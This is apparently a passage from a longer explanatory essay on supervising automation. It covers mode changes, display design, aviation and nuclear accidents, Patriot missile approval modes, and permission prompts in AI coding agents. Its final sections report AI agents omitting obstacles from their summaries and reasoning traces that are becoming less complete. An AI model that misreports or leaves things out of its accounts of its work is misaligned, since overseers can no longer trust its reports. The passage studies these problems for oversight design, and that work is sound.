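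Adaptable automation leaves mode changes to the operator. P66 worked this way, and so do AI coding agents such as Claude Code, whose user can switch permission modes during a session. Because the operator asks for each change, it doesn't come as a surprise, but the operator has to notice that it is needed and find time to make it. Having more modes also creates more chances for a mode error, in which the operator takes an action that suits one mode while the system is in another.

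Setting every function separately can take more effort than it saves. Christopher Miller and Raja Parasuraman therefore proposed delegation interfaces, in which the operator calls a "play", as a coach does in American football. A play is a named plan that the software can break into steps. Someone supervising several drones might call "search this valley" and leave the rest to the software, or might also specify which drone goes first and which ridge to avoid. The level of automation depends on how much the operator specifies, so it can change with each order. However, a play only covers situations that its designers foresaw, and an overloaded operator may have no attention left to choose one.

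In adaptive automation, the machine changes the mode. *Supporting Human-Automation Collaboration Through Dynamic Function Allocation* describes a hybrid, tested on simulated robot-arm tasks, that switches modes by itself but lets operators override its choice when they see a need and have the time.

### Triggers and the switching rule

An adaptive system needs a trigger, which is a measurement or event that causes it to change modes. *The Adaptive Function Allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) Program* (Morrison, 1993), a collection of US Navy research, covers the main kinds of trigger.

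Events are the simplest trigger for changing modes. For example, the system starts certain defensive measures if a hostile aircraft appears. Such a rule is easy to build and easy for a pilot to learn, but it works the same way whether the pilot is busy or idle.

A system can instead track the operator's performance and step in when errors increase. But harm may already have begun by then, or the operator may have been about to correct the mistake. Physiological signals such as heart rate, pupil size or brain activity might give an earlier warning, but they are noisy and differ between people. *A Systematic Review of Ground Truth Labeling and Prediction*, which covers 75 studies from 2015 to 2025, treats prediction for new users as one of the field's main challenges. It also found that about 28% of the studies trained or checked their models against workload ratings that people gave after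 the task, which are an unreliable standard for a signal that changes by the second.

Another option is to calculate workload from the tasks themselves. *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2025), a US Army study, did this for all 192 combinations of subtasks in a simple flight simulator. The system displayed the workload of the past ten seconds and projected it five seconds ahead. The projection relied on the simulator's list of coming tasks, a list that a real flight does not provide.

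Whatever the trigger, the aim is usually to keep the operator within what *Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control* calls a band of "proper" workload, since too little work lets attention slip. The simplest rule, a single threshold, can pass a task back and forth repeatedly. Suppose the machine takes over a task whenever workload exceeds 70 on some scale and returns it when workload falls below 70. The operator reaches 72, and the machine takes a task that accounts for 20 points. Workload drops to 52, so the machine returns the task, which raises workload to 72 and makes the machine take it again.

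The usual cure is to have two thresholds, an upper one, H, for taking the task and a lower one, L, for returning it. Taking a task worth D points just above H leaves the operator at about H − D. The task stays with the machine only if that is still above L, so

H − L > D

With H at 70 and D at 20, L has to be below 50. The gap between H and L needs to be somewhat wider than D to allow for measurement noise, and a minimum time between changes also helps. If the gap is very wide, however, the machine will keep the task long after the operator could have taken it back.

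One experiment in Morrison's collection suggests that frequent switching hurts performance. Participants in a flight simulation could hand a tracking task to the computer for two minutes at a time, and did so between 3 and 10 times per 20-minute session. In other sessions the computer made the switches, copying the timing that another participant had chosen. In preliminary results, performance fell as the number of switches rose, and the drop was smaller when participants controlled the switching. Copying the timing allows a fair comparison between participant and computer control, but it makes the experiment a weak test of adaptive automation, because the computer's switches were unrelated to the current participant's needs.

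Automation can take over a whole task or only part of it, and taking over part does not always help. In another of the Navy experiments, the automation handled some engine warnings and left others to the participant, and workload went up. Participants had to spot each warning and then work out whether they or the automation should handle it.

### Experiments on temporary changes

Adaptive automation can also return work to people who have too little of it. In *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) tested whether a short period of manual control would make people better at catching the automation's failures. Participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges. The system sometimes missed a fault, which the participants were supposed to catch.

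Morrison's collection contains an early report of the experiment, which had 18 non-pilot participants and three 30-minute sessions. One group watched the gauges without automatic help for ten minutes in the middle of the second session. A second group did so only if their detection rate had been below a set level. For a third group the system stayed on throughout. In the first 40 minutes all three groups caught about 35% of the failures. Just after the manual period the first two groups caught about 60%, while the third caught about 30%. The benefit faded over the following blocks, but a further experiment found that a second manual period could renew it. Experienced pilots also improved after a manual period, from a higher starting point.

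The gain is large for ten minutes of work. It is weaker evidence about triggers, because the two groups that returned to manual control did about equally well. A related report gives the criterion as 57%, and with an average near 35%, most of the second group must have missed it and been treated the same way as the first. A timer might do as well as a system that measures each operator. The participants also met failures often enough for researchers to calculate a detection rate every ten minutes, whereas a working pilot may go months without a failure.

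Kaber and Endsley (2004), in *The effects of level of automation and adaptive automation on human performance*, varied both the level of automation and the time spent in it. Thirty people ran a simulated control task while watching a gauge. They worked at one of five levels of automation for 0, 20, 40, 60 or 100% of the time and by hand for the rest. Kaber's dissertation, *The effect of level of automation and adaptive automation on performance*, appears to report the same experiment.

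The level of automation mostly determined how well people did the main task and how aware they were of the situation. The share of time under automation mostly determined how heavy the work felt and how well they watched the gauge. The two also interacted. The best level overall was one at which the person decides what to do and the machine carries it out, but that level did not do best at 100% automation, the share that otherwise gave the best results. A designer therefore cannot choose a good level and a good schedule separately and expect them to work well together. The schedule was fixed in advance, so the results apply to preset alternation between manual and automatic control, not to a machine that responds to its operator.

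The broadest summary is *Teaming With Technology* (Johnson, 2025), a meta-analysis of 35 studies published since 2000. It expresses each effect as Hedges' g, the difference between two group averages divided by the spread of individual scores.

| Outcome | Average effect (g) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Task performance | 0.35 | 0.10 to 0.60 |
| Safety and handling of failures | 0.30 | 0.05 to 0.55 |
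| Reduction in workload | 0.50 | 0.25 to 0.75 |
| Trust | 0.40 | Wider than the others |

A g of 0.35 means that the average person with adaptive automation did better than about 64% of those without it. Triggers based on the operator's state had the strongest effects, followed by those based on events. Triggers based on performance had the smallest and least consistent effects.

These averages do not show whether the machine or the user should make the change, because Johnson counted a study as adaptive in either case. The comparison groups include fully manual work as well as fixed automation, and almost any help will reduce workload compared with none. The figures are also approximate. The three intervals given in full have exactly the same width, and the paper does not list the 35 studies with their individual results. No study measured whether operators kept their skills in the long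 term. The direction of the findings is plausible, and the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, reached a similar view in its own review. It found that adaptive automation generally improved performance and helped operators recognise failures, but that there was little guidance on how to design such systems.

### When the machine's change surprises the operator

Machine-initiated changes can catch people unprepared. An operator who is making a correction when the machine takes over the task may work against it. An operator who suddenly gets a task back has to work out its state first, and may not even realise they have it. Some experiments that Johnson cites support this. Changes triggered by poor performance sometimes made people more tired and anxious than changes triggered by events or by the operators themselves, perhaps because a takeover that follows a mistake feels like a reprimand.

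Vogl and colleagues tested the objection with 24 Army aviators, who averaged about 2,600 flight hours. In some sessions the system took over a subtask without asking. In others it suggested the change and the aviator decided. Asking first had a large effect on awareness. The method of handover accounted for 58% of the variation in the awareness measures that other factors in the analysis left unexplained. Asking first had no clear effect on workload, although each suggestion required a decision.

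The aviators also trusted the system more when it asked first, but trust was measured partly by how little they looked at tasks the system was handling. Vogl and colleagues treat less looking as a sign of well-judged trust, whereas in the experiments on failure detection, looking too little was the problem. Which interpretation is right depends on how often the automation fails, so the gain in trust supports asking first less strongly than the gain in awareness does.

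Defenders of adaptive automation reply that operators often fail to ask for help when they need it most. In one of the Navy experiments, tired participants who were managing their fuel badly rarely used the automation available to them. A purely adaptable system would have left them without help. A system that suggests a change and waits for approval also can't help a pilot who is unconscious.

Another reply is that designers can reduce the surprise by warning users before each change and giving them an easy way to refuse it. Johnson recommends that the system also explain why it is switching. But in the Army results, displays with more information about the automation's state and reasons raised users' workload and lowered their awareness. Users of the simulator were already handling four tasks at once, and a longer explanation gave them more to read. A short signal that names the task and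 who or what is taking it over may be enough, with the reasons available on request.

The objection is strongest against changes that save only a little work, since a brief delay while the operator decides does almost no harm, and weakest when a delay could be fatal. Vogl and colleagues therefore recommend that the system normally ask first and take over by force only in emergencies such as an imminent collision, giving a reason and a quick way for the crew to take back control.

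## Displays that show what the machine is doing

An operator can reverse a mode change only after noticing it, and noticing it depends largely on the display. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, operators misread the state of one valve for more than two hours because of how a single indicator light was wired.

On 28 March 1979 the pumps that fed water to the plant's steam generators stopped. Pressure in the reactor's cooling system rose, and a relief valve opened, as it should, to let out steam and water. The valve should have closed 13 seconds into the accident, when the pressure had dropped. A light on the control panel indicated that the electric power holding the valve open had gone off, so the operators assumed that the valve had shut. But it had stuck open, and it stayed that way for 2 hours and 22 minutes. About 32,000 gallons of coolant, over a third of the system's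 capacity, escaped in the first 100 minutes, and the top of the core later boiled dry and overheated.

The light showed the command sent to the valve, not the valve's position. A sensor on the valve would have shown its position, and a flow meter in the drain pipe would have shown any flow. The operators did have a temperature reading from that pipe, which reached 285°F. One emergency procedure treated 200°F as a sign of an open valve, but the crew dismissed the reading because a leak had kept the pipe near 200°F for some time.

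Operators can also fail to act on an accurate light. Two other lights correctly showed that valves on the emergency water lines were closed, but a yellow maintenance tag covered one of the lights, and nobody acted on either for eight minutes. More than 100 alarms went off in the first minutes, and one operator said later that he would have liked to throw the alarm panel away.

### What a supervisor needs to see

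Someone supervising a machine needs five pieces of information:

- the true state of the process, measured as directly as possible
- the active mode
- the armed mode, which will take over when some condition is met
- the target the machine is working towards
- who or what has control of each function

Airline crews in the 1990s often lacked some information about what their automation was doing. A team assembled by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) repeatedly heard crews wonder why the automation had just done something, what it was up to at that moment and what to expect from it afterwards. The team's report, *The Interfaces Between Flightcrews and Modern Flight Deck Systems* (1996), records concern about mode awareness for every aircraft type the team examined.

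### Reading a mode annunciator

An airliner displays its modes on a mode annunciator, a strip of abbreviations usually on the same screen as the attitude, speed and altitude. *Autoflight Audit* (Rosenkrans, 2008) reproduces a generic two-line version used in NASA research. The top line shows the engaged modes in green, one for roll and one for pitch. The line below shows armed modes in white.

Suppose an aircraft is level at 5,000 feet and a controller clears it to climb to 10,000. The pilot sets 10,000 as the target and selects a climb of 1,500 feet per minute. The annunciator shows "VS", for vertical speed, in green. Underneath, it shows "ALTS", for the selected altitude, in white, meaning that this mode is armed but not yet controlling anything. Just before 10,000 feet, the autopilot captures the altitude: ALTS moves to the top line and turns green, VS disappears, and the aircraft begins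 to level off. The pilot touches nothing at that moment, and only the annunciator shows the change before the aircraft responds.

Pilots expect captures, but they usually don't expect a reversion, in which the system drops out of the selected mode into another. On some Boeing aircraft the autopilot follows a programmed descent path in a mode labelled "VNAV PTH". If the speed strays too far from its target, the aircraft stops following the path and will probably miss the next altitude restriction. The label changes to "VNAV SPD", so the pilot has to notice the reversion from three changed letters. In a 2007 incident that Rosenkrans describes, turbulence from another aircraft knocked a Boeing 737's autopilot out of the mode that was turning the plane to an assigned heading. Neither pilot noticed until a controller called, by which time they were about 70 degrees off course.

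The FAA team favored continuing to display brief transitional modes such as altitude capture, because an aircraft in one of these modes may respond differently to the pilot's next action. The team had received a suggestion to stop displaying them, since pilots cannot select these modes and do not need to act on them.

### Why switch position does not count

US certification rules for large aircraft require the flight guidance system to indicate its current mode, including armed modes, transitions and reversions (14 CFR 25.1329(i)). The same paragraph states that "Selector switch position is not an acceptable means of indication."

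Like the valve light at Three Mile Island, a cockpit mode switch shows the last command, which may differ from what the system is doing. The system may have refused the command, or accepted it and since moved to another mode by capture or reversion, while the switch stayed where the pilot left it. Lighting up the button does not necessarily help. The FAA team found that on some aircraft the buttons lit up when pressed, whether or not the mode had engaged. Pilots were trained to check the annunciator, but some looked at the buttons anyway, partly because the two were far apart.

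The rule took its present form in 2006, in the section's first amendment since 1964. The accompanying FAA guidance recommends drawing attention to a mode's change from armed to engaged, for instance with a box that flashes for about ten seconds. European authorities had imposed a similar condition on the Airbus A320 in the 1980s, which the aircraft met by displaying its active modes, but this did not prevent a later accident.

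### Air Inter 148: two meanings for the same digits

On the evening of 20 January 1992, an Air Inter A320 was approaching Strasbourg with 96 people aboard. The captain had briefed a descent at an angle of 3.3 degrees. On the A320, pilots set the descent with a single knob, and a push-button selected whether the value was an angle or a vertical speed. According to the FAA's *Airbus A320-111*, an angle of 3.3 degrees appeared as "-3.3". A descent of 3,300 feet per minute appeared in the same window as "-33", because the display left off the last two zeros.

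The two settings give very different descents:

descent rate in feet per minute ≈ 101 × ground speed in knots × tan(angle)

At 150 knots, a 3.3-degree descent angle is a descent rate of about 880 feet per minute. The aircraft descended almost four times as fast. It left 5,000 feet and hit a mountain at 2,620 feet about 45 seconds later, an average of nearly 3,200 feet per minute. Eighty-seven people died.

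The investigators thought the crew had probably used the wrong mode, but could not prove it. The correct mode label appeared near the digits and on the main flight screen. The French Commission of Investigation's *Recommendations Relating to the Ergonomics of the Aircraft-Crew Interface* (1993) nevertheless faults the design, because pilots had to look straight at small letters and decode them, and a pilot who only glanced could get the wrong impression. It recommends repeating the target value on the main flight screen, where pilots were supposed to check the result of an order, and expressing it in unambiguous units. The window on later aircraft shows "-3300".

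A better window would have addressed only one of the causes. Air Inter had not fitted the aircraft with a ground proximity warning system, and the two pilots barely communicated. Both were concentrating on lining up with the runway. According to the commission, the display encouraged this by showing them a map of their horizontal position but no equivalent picture of their height above the terrain. About 30 seconds into the descent, the captain remarked that they needed to watch it. The commission did not think that training alone could prevent a repetition, because some crews will always be distracted from cross-checking.

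### Asiana 214: a target that nothing was pursuing

On 6 July 2013, the crew of an Asiana Boeing 777 approaching San Francisco set a speed of 137 knots and expected the autothrottle to maintain it. Three seconds before the aircraft hit the sea wall in front of the runway, it was flying at 103 knots, according to AIN (2014), an aviation news service. Three of the 307 people aboard died.

*Aircraft Accident Report AAR 14 01*, by the US National Transportation Safety Board, traces the loss of speed to a chain of mode changes. The aircraft was too high, so the pilot flying selected a mode called flight level change speed to descend faster. In this mode, the aircraft flies to the altitude set on the panel. The crew had set 3,000 feet, which was above the aircraft, so it began to climb. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. That put the autothrottle into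 a mode called HOLD, in which it does not move the levers or control the speed. The pilot then lowered the nose, which hid the problem for a while because a descending aircraft loses speed more slowly.

None of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed the change to HOLD. Slides in the NTSB's *Operational Factors* show that the pilot flying had not called out the selection that started the sequence. AIN's *Asiana 214* reports that the monitoring pilot was probably waiting for the speed to drop far enough to extend the flaps. One of the crew asked for more power about seven seconds before impact.

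The annunciator was accurate throughout, but HOLD is a poor name for a mode that does not hold speed. The 137 knots also remained set, as though the autothrottle were still working towards it. Of the five items a supervisor needs, the missing one was who had control, which for speed was nobody. Asiana blamed the autothrottle's design. Boeing replied that the pilots had departed from procedure and so caused the condition in which the autothrottle did not resume control. Both accounts can be true, but neither explains how three trained people all missed the word HOLD.

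### How often pilots miss a mode change

Nadine Sarter and David Woods of Ohio State University had been studying that problem for two decades. Their NASA report *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* (1993) brought together their early work. They first collected airline pilots' accounts of being surprised by the flight management system, then had 20 pilots fly a simulated flight containing similar situations. The pilots could operate the system in routine conditions, but in unusual situations under time pressure, many had gaps in their knowledge of how its modes worked and lost track of which was active. In a later A320 simulator study, they found that pilots were still surprised by the automation and often failed to step in when it did something unwanted.

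In an eye-tracking experiment described in *Automation Monitoring* (Mumaw, 2000), 20 pilots from two US airlines, all of whom flew only the Boeing 747-400, made a one-hour simulated flight from San Francisco to Los Angeles. Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens reported in 2007 that the pilots watched speed, altitude and attitude far more than the mode annunciator. The pilots often did not check that a mode they had selected was engaged, and often missed automatic mode changes.

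Rosenkrans reports that Boeing researchers put the share of undetected mode changes at 30 to 40%, even with a green box drawn round each new mode. Adding pilots helps less than it would if they missed changes independently, because whatever distracts one tends to distract the others. With independent misses at a rate of 35% each, two pilots would both miss about 12% of changes, and three would all miss about 4%. Rosenkrans also cites a 1995 simulator experiment in which researchers triggered vertical mode changes that the pilots had not commanded. Although the annunciator showed each change normally, 11 of the 12 pilots strayed significantly from the intended path. The experiment was a harsher test than ordinary flying, where pilots expect most automatic changes.

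The FAA's 1996 report, which drew on incident reports, research and interviews, found that crews tended to discover unexpected automation behaviour from the movement of the aircraft or its controls, even when a display showed the information. Its explanations include brief, easily missed labels, different names for the same mode on different aircraft, and too many modes. Pilots could choose among at least five for a descent. No airline that commented on the question used all the modes it had, but at least one airline wanted each mode. The report is better evidence that these problems were widespread than of how often they led to accidents. It also notes that highly automated aircraft had a better safety record than the previous generation.

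Airlines have had pilots call out every mode change, but some operators consider this a distraction. Rosenkrans describes a Boeing proposal to reduce the roughly 25 modes of a typical airliner to seven and replace the codes with plain descriptions such as "CLIMB" and "LEFT TURN". Pilots would have fewer rules to remember, although the proposal came with no trial showing that they would notice more mode changes.

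### Showing where the vehicle will be

A predictor display draws the vehicle's future position, which spares the operator some mental arithmetic. William Verplank, co-author of the ten-level scale of automation, tested one for undersea robots that send pictures to the surface by sound. Sound carries so little data that one coarse picture takes about eight seconds to transmit. At a depth of about 5,000 feet, signals also take a second to travel each way, so a picture is about nine seconds old when it arrives, and the operator's command takes another second to reach the robot.

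The remedy in Verplank, in *Display Aids for Remote Control of Untethered Undersea Vehicles*, was a square drawn over the old picture, which moved as soon as the operator moved the joystick. A computer on the surface calculated its position:

predicted position = position in the last picture + movement expected from all commands since

In a simulation, operators had to follow two straight ridges. Without the square, they could stay on course only at very low speed, and one ridge took about five minutes and 40 pictures. With it, they completed both ridges in three minutes and 23 pictures. Verplank also found that operators were confused without a second symbol marking where the next picture would come from.

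The simulated sea had no currents. If a real current carried the robot sideways at 0.2 metres per second and the computer's model did not include it, the square would be 2 metres off after ten seconds, and nothing on the screen would show the error. Verplank called the results preliminary and suggested correcting the model whenever a new picture did not match it. Cockpits also have predictors. The Asiana 777's map had an arc marking where the aircraft would reach the selected altitude, but the arc did not help with the aircraft's speed, which nobody was controlling.

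### Showing the limits of the process

Ecological displays, which Kim Vicente and Jens Rasmussen developed from the late 1980s, show operators the physical limits of a process and how close the process is to them. The Three Mile Island operators had separate readings for pressure, temperature and water level. The level looked high, so they cut back the emergency pumps. But water boils at a lower temperature when the pressure drops, and the pressure was falling while the temperature stayed constant. On a graph of pressure against temperature with the boiling line drawn in, a dot for the coolant would have moved steadily towards the line and reached it about five and a half minutes into the accident.

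In laboratory experiments with a simulated water-heating plant, Vicente and colleagues found that people diagnosed faults more accurately with an ecological display than with a conventional one. The participants were mostly students, and the plant was small. An ecological display can also show only the limits that engineers know and can measure.

In 1985, a China Airlines 747 lost power in one engine while the autopilot was flying. The autopilot compensated for the uneven thrust until it reached the limit of its control movement. Because the aircraft flew on much as before, the captain did not realise the engine had failed. When the autopilot disengaged, the aircraft rolled and dived steeply before the captain regained control. A gauge of how much correction the autopilot was applying would have shown the problem growing. FAA guidance now suggests alerting pilots in such cases while they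 still have time to take over by hand.

### Showing the machine's reasons

Designers call a display "transparent" if it shows what a machine is doing and why, or the data it is working from. *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction* (Wickens, 2021) reports a test with 48 people who had air traffic control experience. A program advised them on how to keep aircraft apart, for example by telling one to climb. Its advice was good for several blocks of traffic. Then it gave its first bad advice, which directed one of two aircraft towards a third. Half the participants also had a side view showing the aircraft's heights, which an ordinary radar screen does not draw.

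At the first bad recommendation, performance fell sharply among participants without the side view and much less among those who had it. The side view also helped slightly when the advice was good. Wickens calls this a possible "free lunch", since the side view reduced the harm from a failure without reducing the benefit of automation. But it displayed the traffic, not the program's reasoning, so controllers could check the advice against the facts. This is probably more useful than an explanation, because a program that has overlooked an aircraft will leave it out of the explanation too.

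*Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (Vu, Haase and colleagues, 2025) cites a nuclear plant study in which operators supervised better when they could see which automatic components were running and how they interacted. Koen van de Merwe, Steven Mallam and Salman Nazir reviewed 17 experiments in 2022 and found that such displays generally improved awareness and performance, mostly without adding workload, though the benefit varied with the task and with how well the information fitted into the main display. The Army aviators tested by Vogl and colleagues were an exception on both counts.

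Reading also takes time. At four words a second, a 40-word explanation takes ten seconds to read, longer than the Asiana crew had left when one of them asked for power. A controller planning several minutes ahead has time for this, but for faster tasks a picture the operator can read at a glance is more useful.

### When the machine writes its own display

The user of an AI agent needs to know the same five things as a pilot: what has changed in the files or accounts, which permission mode is active, what the agent will do next, how it has interpreted the task, and whether it is working or waiting for an answer. Software outside the agent can show some of these, such as the permission mode. The user learns much of the rest from what the agent writes about its own work.

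When an agent summarizes its own work, the display is part of the machine it is supposed to monitor. An altimeter can reveal an autopilot's mistakes because it does not depend on the autopilot, but an agent that misunderstands a task is likely to repeat the misunderstanding in its summary. The agent may also report "I have updated the records" based only on having sent the command, just as the light at Three Mile Island showed only that a valve had been sent the command to close. A better display would put the summary next to evidence from other software, such as a comparison of the files before and after, the output of the test program, or the balance that the bank's own system reports.

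Omissions are harder to catch than false statements because the user has nothing to check. An agent that skips a step because it cannot open a file may still write a summary in which every sentence is true. The user would find the omission only by comparing the result with the original request. In November 2026, OpenAI found that its new models failed to mention such obstacles more often in two tests.

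Many models also write out intermediate reasoning before they act, and developers use it as a second display. The text may omit some of what led to the answer, and the UK AI Security Institute found in December 2026 that it is becoming less complete. Visible reasoning is still valuable when it reveals a problem, but the absence of a visible problem is weaker evidence that there is none.

People who review an agent's work afterwards also need to see whether their corrections have any effect. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) followed eight university tutors for three months as they reviewed an AI learning assistant's conversations with 159 students. The tutors found the work repetitive and could not tell whether their feedback mattered. Partway through, the researchers added six features to the interface. A filter for choosing conversations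 made the work more interesting, and a way to share cases with other tutors gave them a sense of community. The tutors were still unsure whether their feedback mattered, and no change to the interface could have resolved this, because the course had used their feedback to update the assistant only once. Eight tutors are too few for statistical conclusions, and the study examined their experience of the work rather than how many errors they caught.

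## Approving an action beforehand or vetoing it in time

A good display shows an operator what a machine is about to do, but the procedure that follows determines whether the operator can prevent it. In management by consent, level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, the machine proposes an action and waits for the operator to approve it. In management by exception, which covers levels 6 and 7, the machine acts unless the operator vetoes or interrupts it.

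Suppose a program at a waterworks detects that a pump is overheating and calculates that it should stop. Under consent, the program shows the operator the pump's name and temperature and stops the pump only if the operator approves. If the operator is out of the room, the pump keeps running and may burn out. Under exception, the program can show the same proposal and information, but it stops the pump after 60 seconds unless the operator cancels. If nobody is there to cancel, part of the town may lose water pressure. The designer has to choose between the two by working out whether failing to stop the pump or stopping it unnecessarily would do more damage.

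### The default and the deadline

The time allowed matters as much as the default. Suppose a machine makes 100 proposals, of which 90 are good and 10 are bad. The operator correctly judges every proposal they review but can't review all of them in time.

| Share answered in time | Good actions done, consent | Bad actions done, consent | Good actions done, exception | Bad actions done, exception |
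|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 72 | 0 | 90 | 2 |
| 10% | 9 | 0 | 90 | 9 |

Requiring the operator's approval (consent) and letting the machine act unless the operator vetoes it (exception) give similar results when there is plenty of time. When there is very little, waiting for consent nearly stops the machine, while under exception the operator has almost no chance to use the veto. A designer who needs fast action will therefore tend to choose exception in the situations where a veto is least useful.

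The table assumes perfect judgement. An operator who approves everything without reading it lets all ten bad actions through under consent, just as an absent operator does under exception. Both failures occurred in the US Army's Patriot missile system during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

### Patriot's two modes

The Patriot system shoots down aircraft and ballistic missiles. Hawley, who worked with it for more than 35 years as an Army psychologist, describes its two firing modes in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only after an operator authorises the shot. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator halts it. In both modes, the operator can still abort the missile in flight. Bertuccelli's MIT course project, *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study* (2004), equates the two modes with management by consent and management by exception, respectively.

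Bertuccelli also estimates that detecting a launch takes about 20 seconds, that an officer then needs 10 to 60 seconds to check the launch, the predicted point of impact and the target's identity, and that choosing a launcher and loading the data takes another 20 seconds. Iraqi ballistic missiles flew for three to seven minutes, so on these figures a crew had time to approve a shot at a single missile. But Hawley considers such engagements too complex and too fast for people to take part in each step, and a crew facing many missiles at once could not keep up.

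When Patriot entered service in 1984, the Army's guidance was not to use its automatic mode. The mode's logic came from Safeguard, a system built to stop nuclear warheads at the edge of space. Patriot operates in lower and more crowded airspace, where it is much easier to mistake one object for another. Crews then used automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War, and according to Hawley, the Army came away trusting it more than the evidence justified.

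### The Tornado: approval without independent evidence

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. The computer of a Patriot missile battery classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and the screen showed it heading straight at the battery. The crew sent an electronic "friend or foe" query, got no answer and launched a missile, killing both men in the Tornado.

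The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) says the Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. Bertuccelli believed that both 2003 shootings of friendly aircraft happened in automatic mode, which is hard to reconcile with this account. If people did decide to fire, an approval step alone would not have saved the Tornado.

The crew had little basis for refusing. They saw the computer's classification and the missing reply, but the computer had already used the missing reply to make that classification, so their check relied largely on the same evidence. A wider view of the air traffic might have contradicted the classification, but the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and the crew had only a radio relay through a neighbouring unit.

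Waiting would also have helped, according to the British board of inquiry, which thought the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained its crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. The board listed eight contributing factors, including this training, the very broad criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile, and a fault in the Tornado's transponder, probably a power failure that the cockpit did not show. US Central Command's investigation, as reported in *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), attributed the misidentification to the transponder. A working transponder would have prevented the shooting, but neither crew could tell that the Tornado's had failed.

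### The F/A-18: a safeguard that became a trigger

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted another check before any shot. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone returned a launcher to "ready". In effect, this added a consent step to a system that would otherwise fire unless an operator vetoed the shot.

On 2 April the screens showed a ballistic missile, which according to Hawley was a false track caused by electromagnetic interference. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for a ballistic missile with its own seeker, found a US Navy F/A-18 instead and killed its pilot.

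On this account the shooting was a mode error. The order to take the launchers off standby sounded like a preparation, and in semi-automatic mode it would have been a harmless one. In automatic mode it was a command to fire, because the standby setting was all that kept the launchers from firing. Hawley thinks the director either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot it under pressure.

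Central Command gave a different version. According to the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), it found that two batteries and the command centre each mistook the aircraft for an incoming missile. Their matching reports made all three more confident, and the centre ordered the launch of two missiles. In this version the people in charge did approve the shot, but the agreement they relied on was weaker evidence than it seemed, because two batteries of the same design can make the same mistake. The two versions also differ on blame. Hawley writes that an Army board recommended reprimanding the director for failing to stop the engagement, while Central Command's spokeswoman said that no disciplinary action was warranted.

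### Trust, training and displays

The Defense Science Board (2005) judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Its crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none did any damage. But coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 missions in the same period, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile. With about 60 Patriot units deployed, the board put the number of possible sightings of friendly aircraft in the millions. Even an error rate of one in a million would produce two false targets in two million sightings. The operating procedure was designed for heavy missile attacks and was poorly suited to airspace crowded with friendly aircraft. The board recommended giving operators more control, with new software, displays and training to support it.

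Training had prepared crews to agree with the machine. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006), in *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*, report that the general who requested their study worried about operators' "absolute trust in automation". In a briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army admitted that twelve years of concentrating on ballistic missiles had weakened crews' skills in keeping track of aircraft. Hawley adds that the Army had shortened training after 1991 and filled much of it with rote drills.

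Hawley and colleagues define "positive human control" as a decision to shoot or hold fire that comes from conscious reasoning rather than from going along with the system's recommendation. By that standard, a crew that presses the button because the symbol is red has not exercised control, although the log will record a human decision. The definition is useful because it separates whether an approval step exists from how good the approval is, but it is hard to apply because an observer cannot easily tell a considered "yes" from a reflexive one.

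A display can make it harder for operators to consider an action carefully before approving or vetoing it. Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, traces the Patriot shootings and other military accidents partly to software that contractors built with too little feedback from operators. Ding's clearest example of a display problem is the Aegis system on the USS *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed 290 people. Aegis had the correct altitudes, which showed the aircraft climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending. The screen had no indicator for rate of climb, so operators had to compare successive altitudes in their heads or on paper. An engineer with combat experience had argued for such an indicator in the 1970s, but managers at the contractor reasonably objected that the display was short of space and that the radar might not measure the rate reliably.

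After the second shooting, the Air Force withdrew the Patriot units' authority to fire without its specific approval for each shot, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often arrives too soon for that, and that the decision effectively removed Patriot from the war. No more missiles came, so nobody found out what harm the delay would have done. The Army later added further checks on firing decisions and taught trainees to question the computer's classifications. Hawley still doubts that people can supervise such a system reliably, which is one reason governments disagree about how much independence to give weapons.

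### Permission prompts and allow rules

Users of AI coding agents make the same kind of decision, with less at stake. Anthropic's Claude Code originally asked for approval before running a command or changing a file. Its permission prompt shows the action and has no deadline. In theory, this is the strongest form of consent, because the action does not proceed unless the user approves it.

Frequent prompts make users' approval a weaker check. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that people approve 97% of them. That rate alone does not show carelessness, since most of the actions are probably safe. But someone who has approved the last fifty commands has little reason to expect trouble from the next one and may stop reading the prompts, a problem known as approval fatigue.

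Many users also approve commands in advance by creating allow rules, which let the agent run any command that matches a pattern without asking. A rule for every command beginning with "python" looks almost as narrow as a rule for a code formatter, but it lets the agent write and run any program, including one that deletes the user's files. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had created an allow rule for shell commands, and many of these rules were broad enough to permit nearly anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips all permission prompts.

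### Auto mode

Auto mode hands the approving to a second AI model, called a classifier because it sorts actions into those to allow and those to block. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three steps for each action:

1. Actions that cannot change anything, such as reading or searching files, go ahead. So do actions that match the user's narrow allow rules, while auto mode suspends the broad ones.
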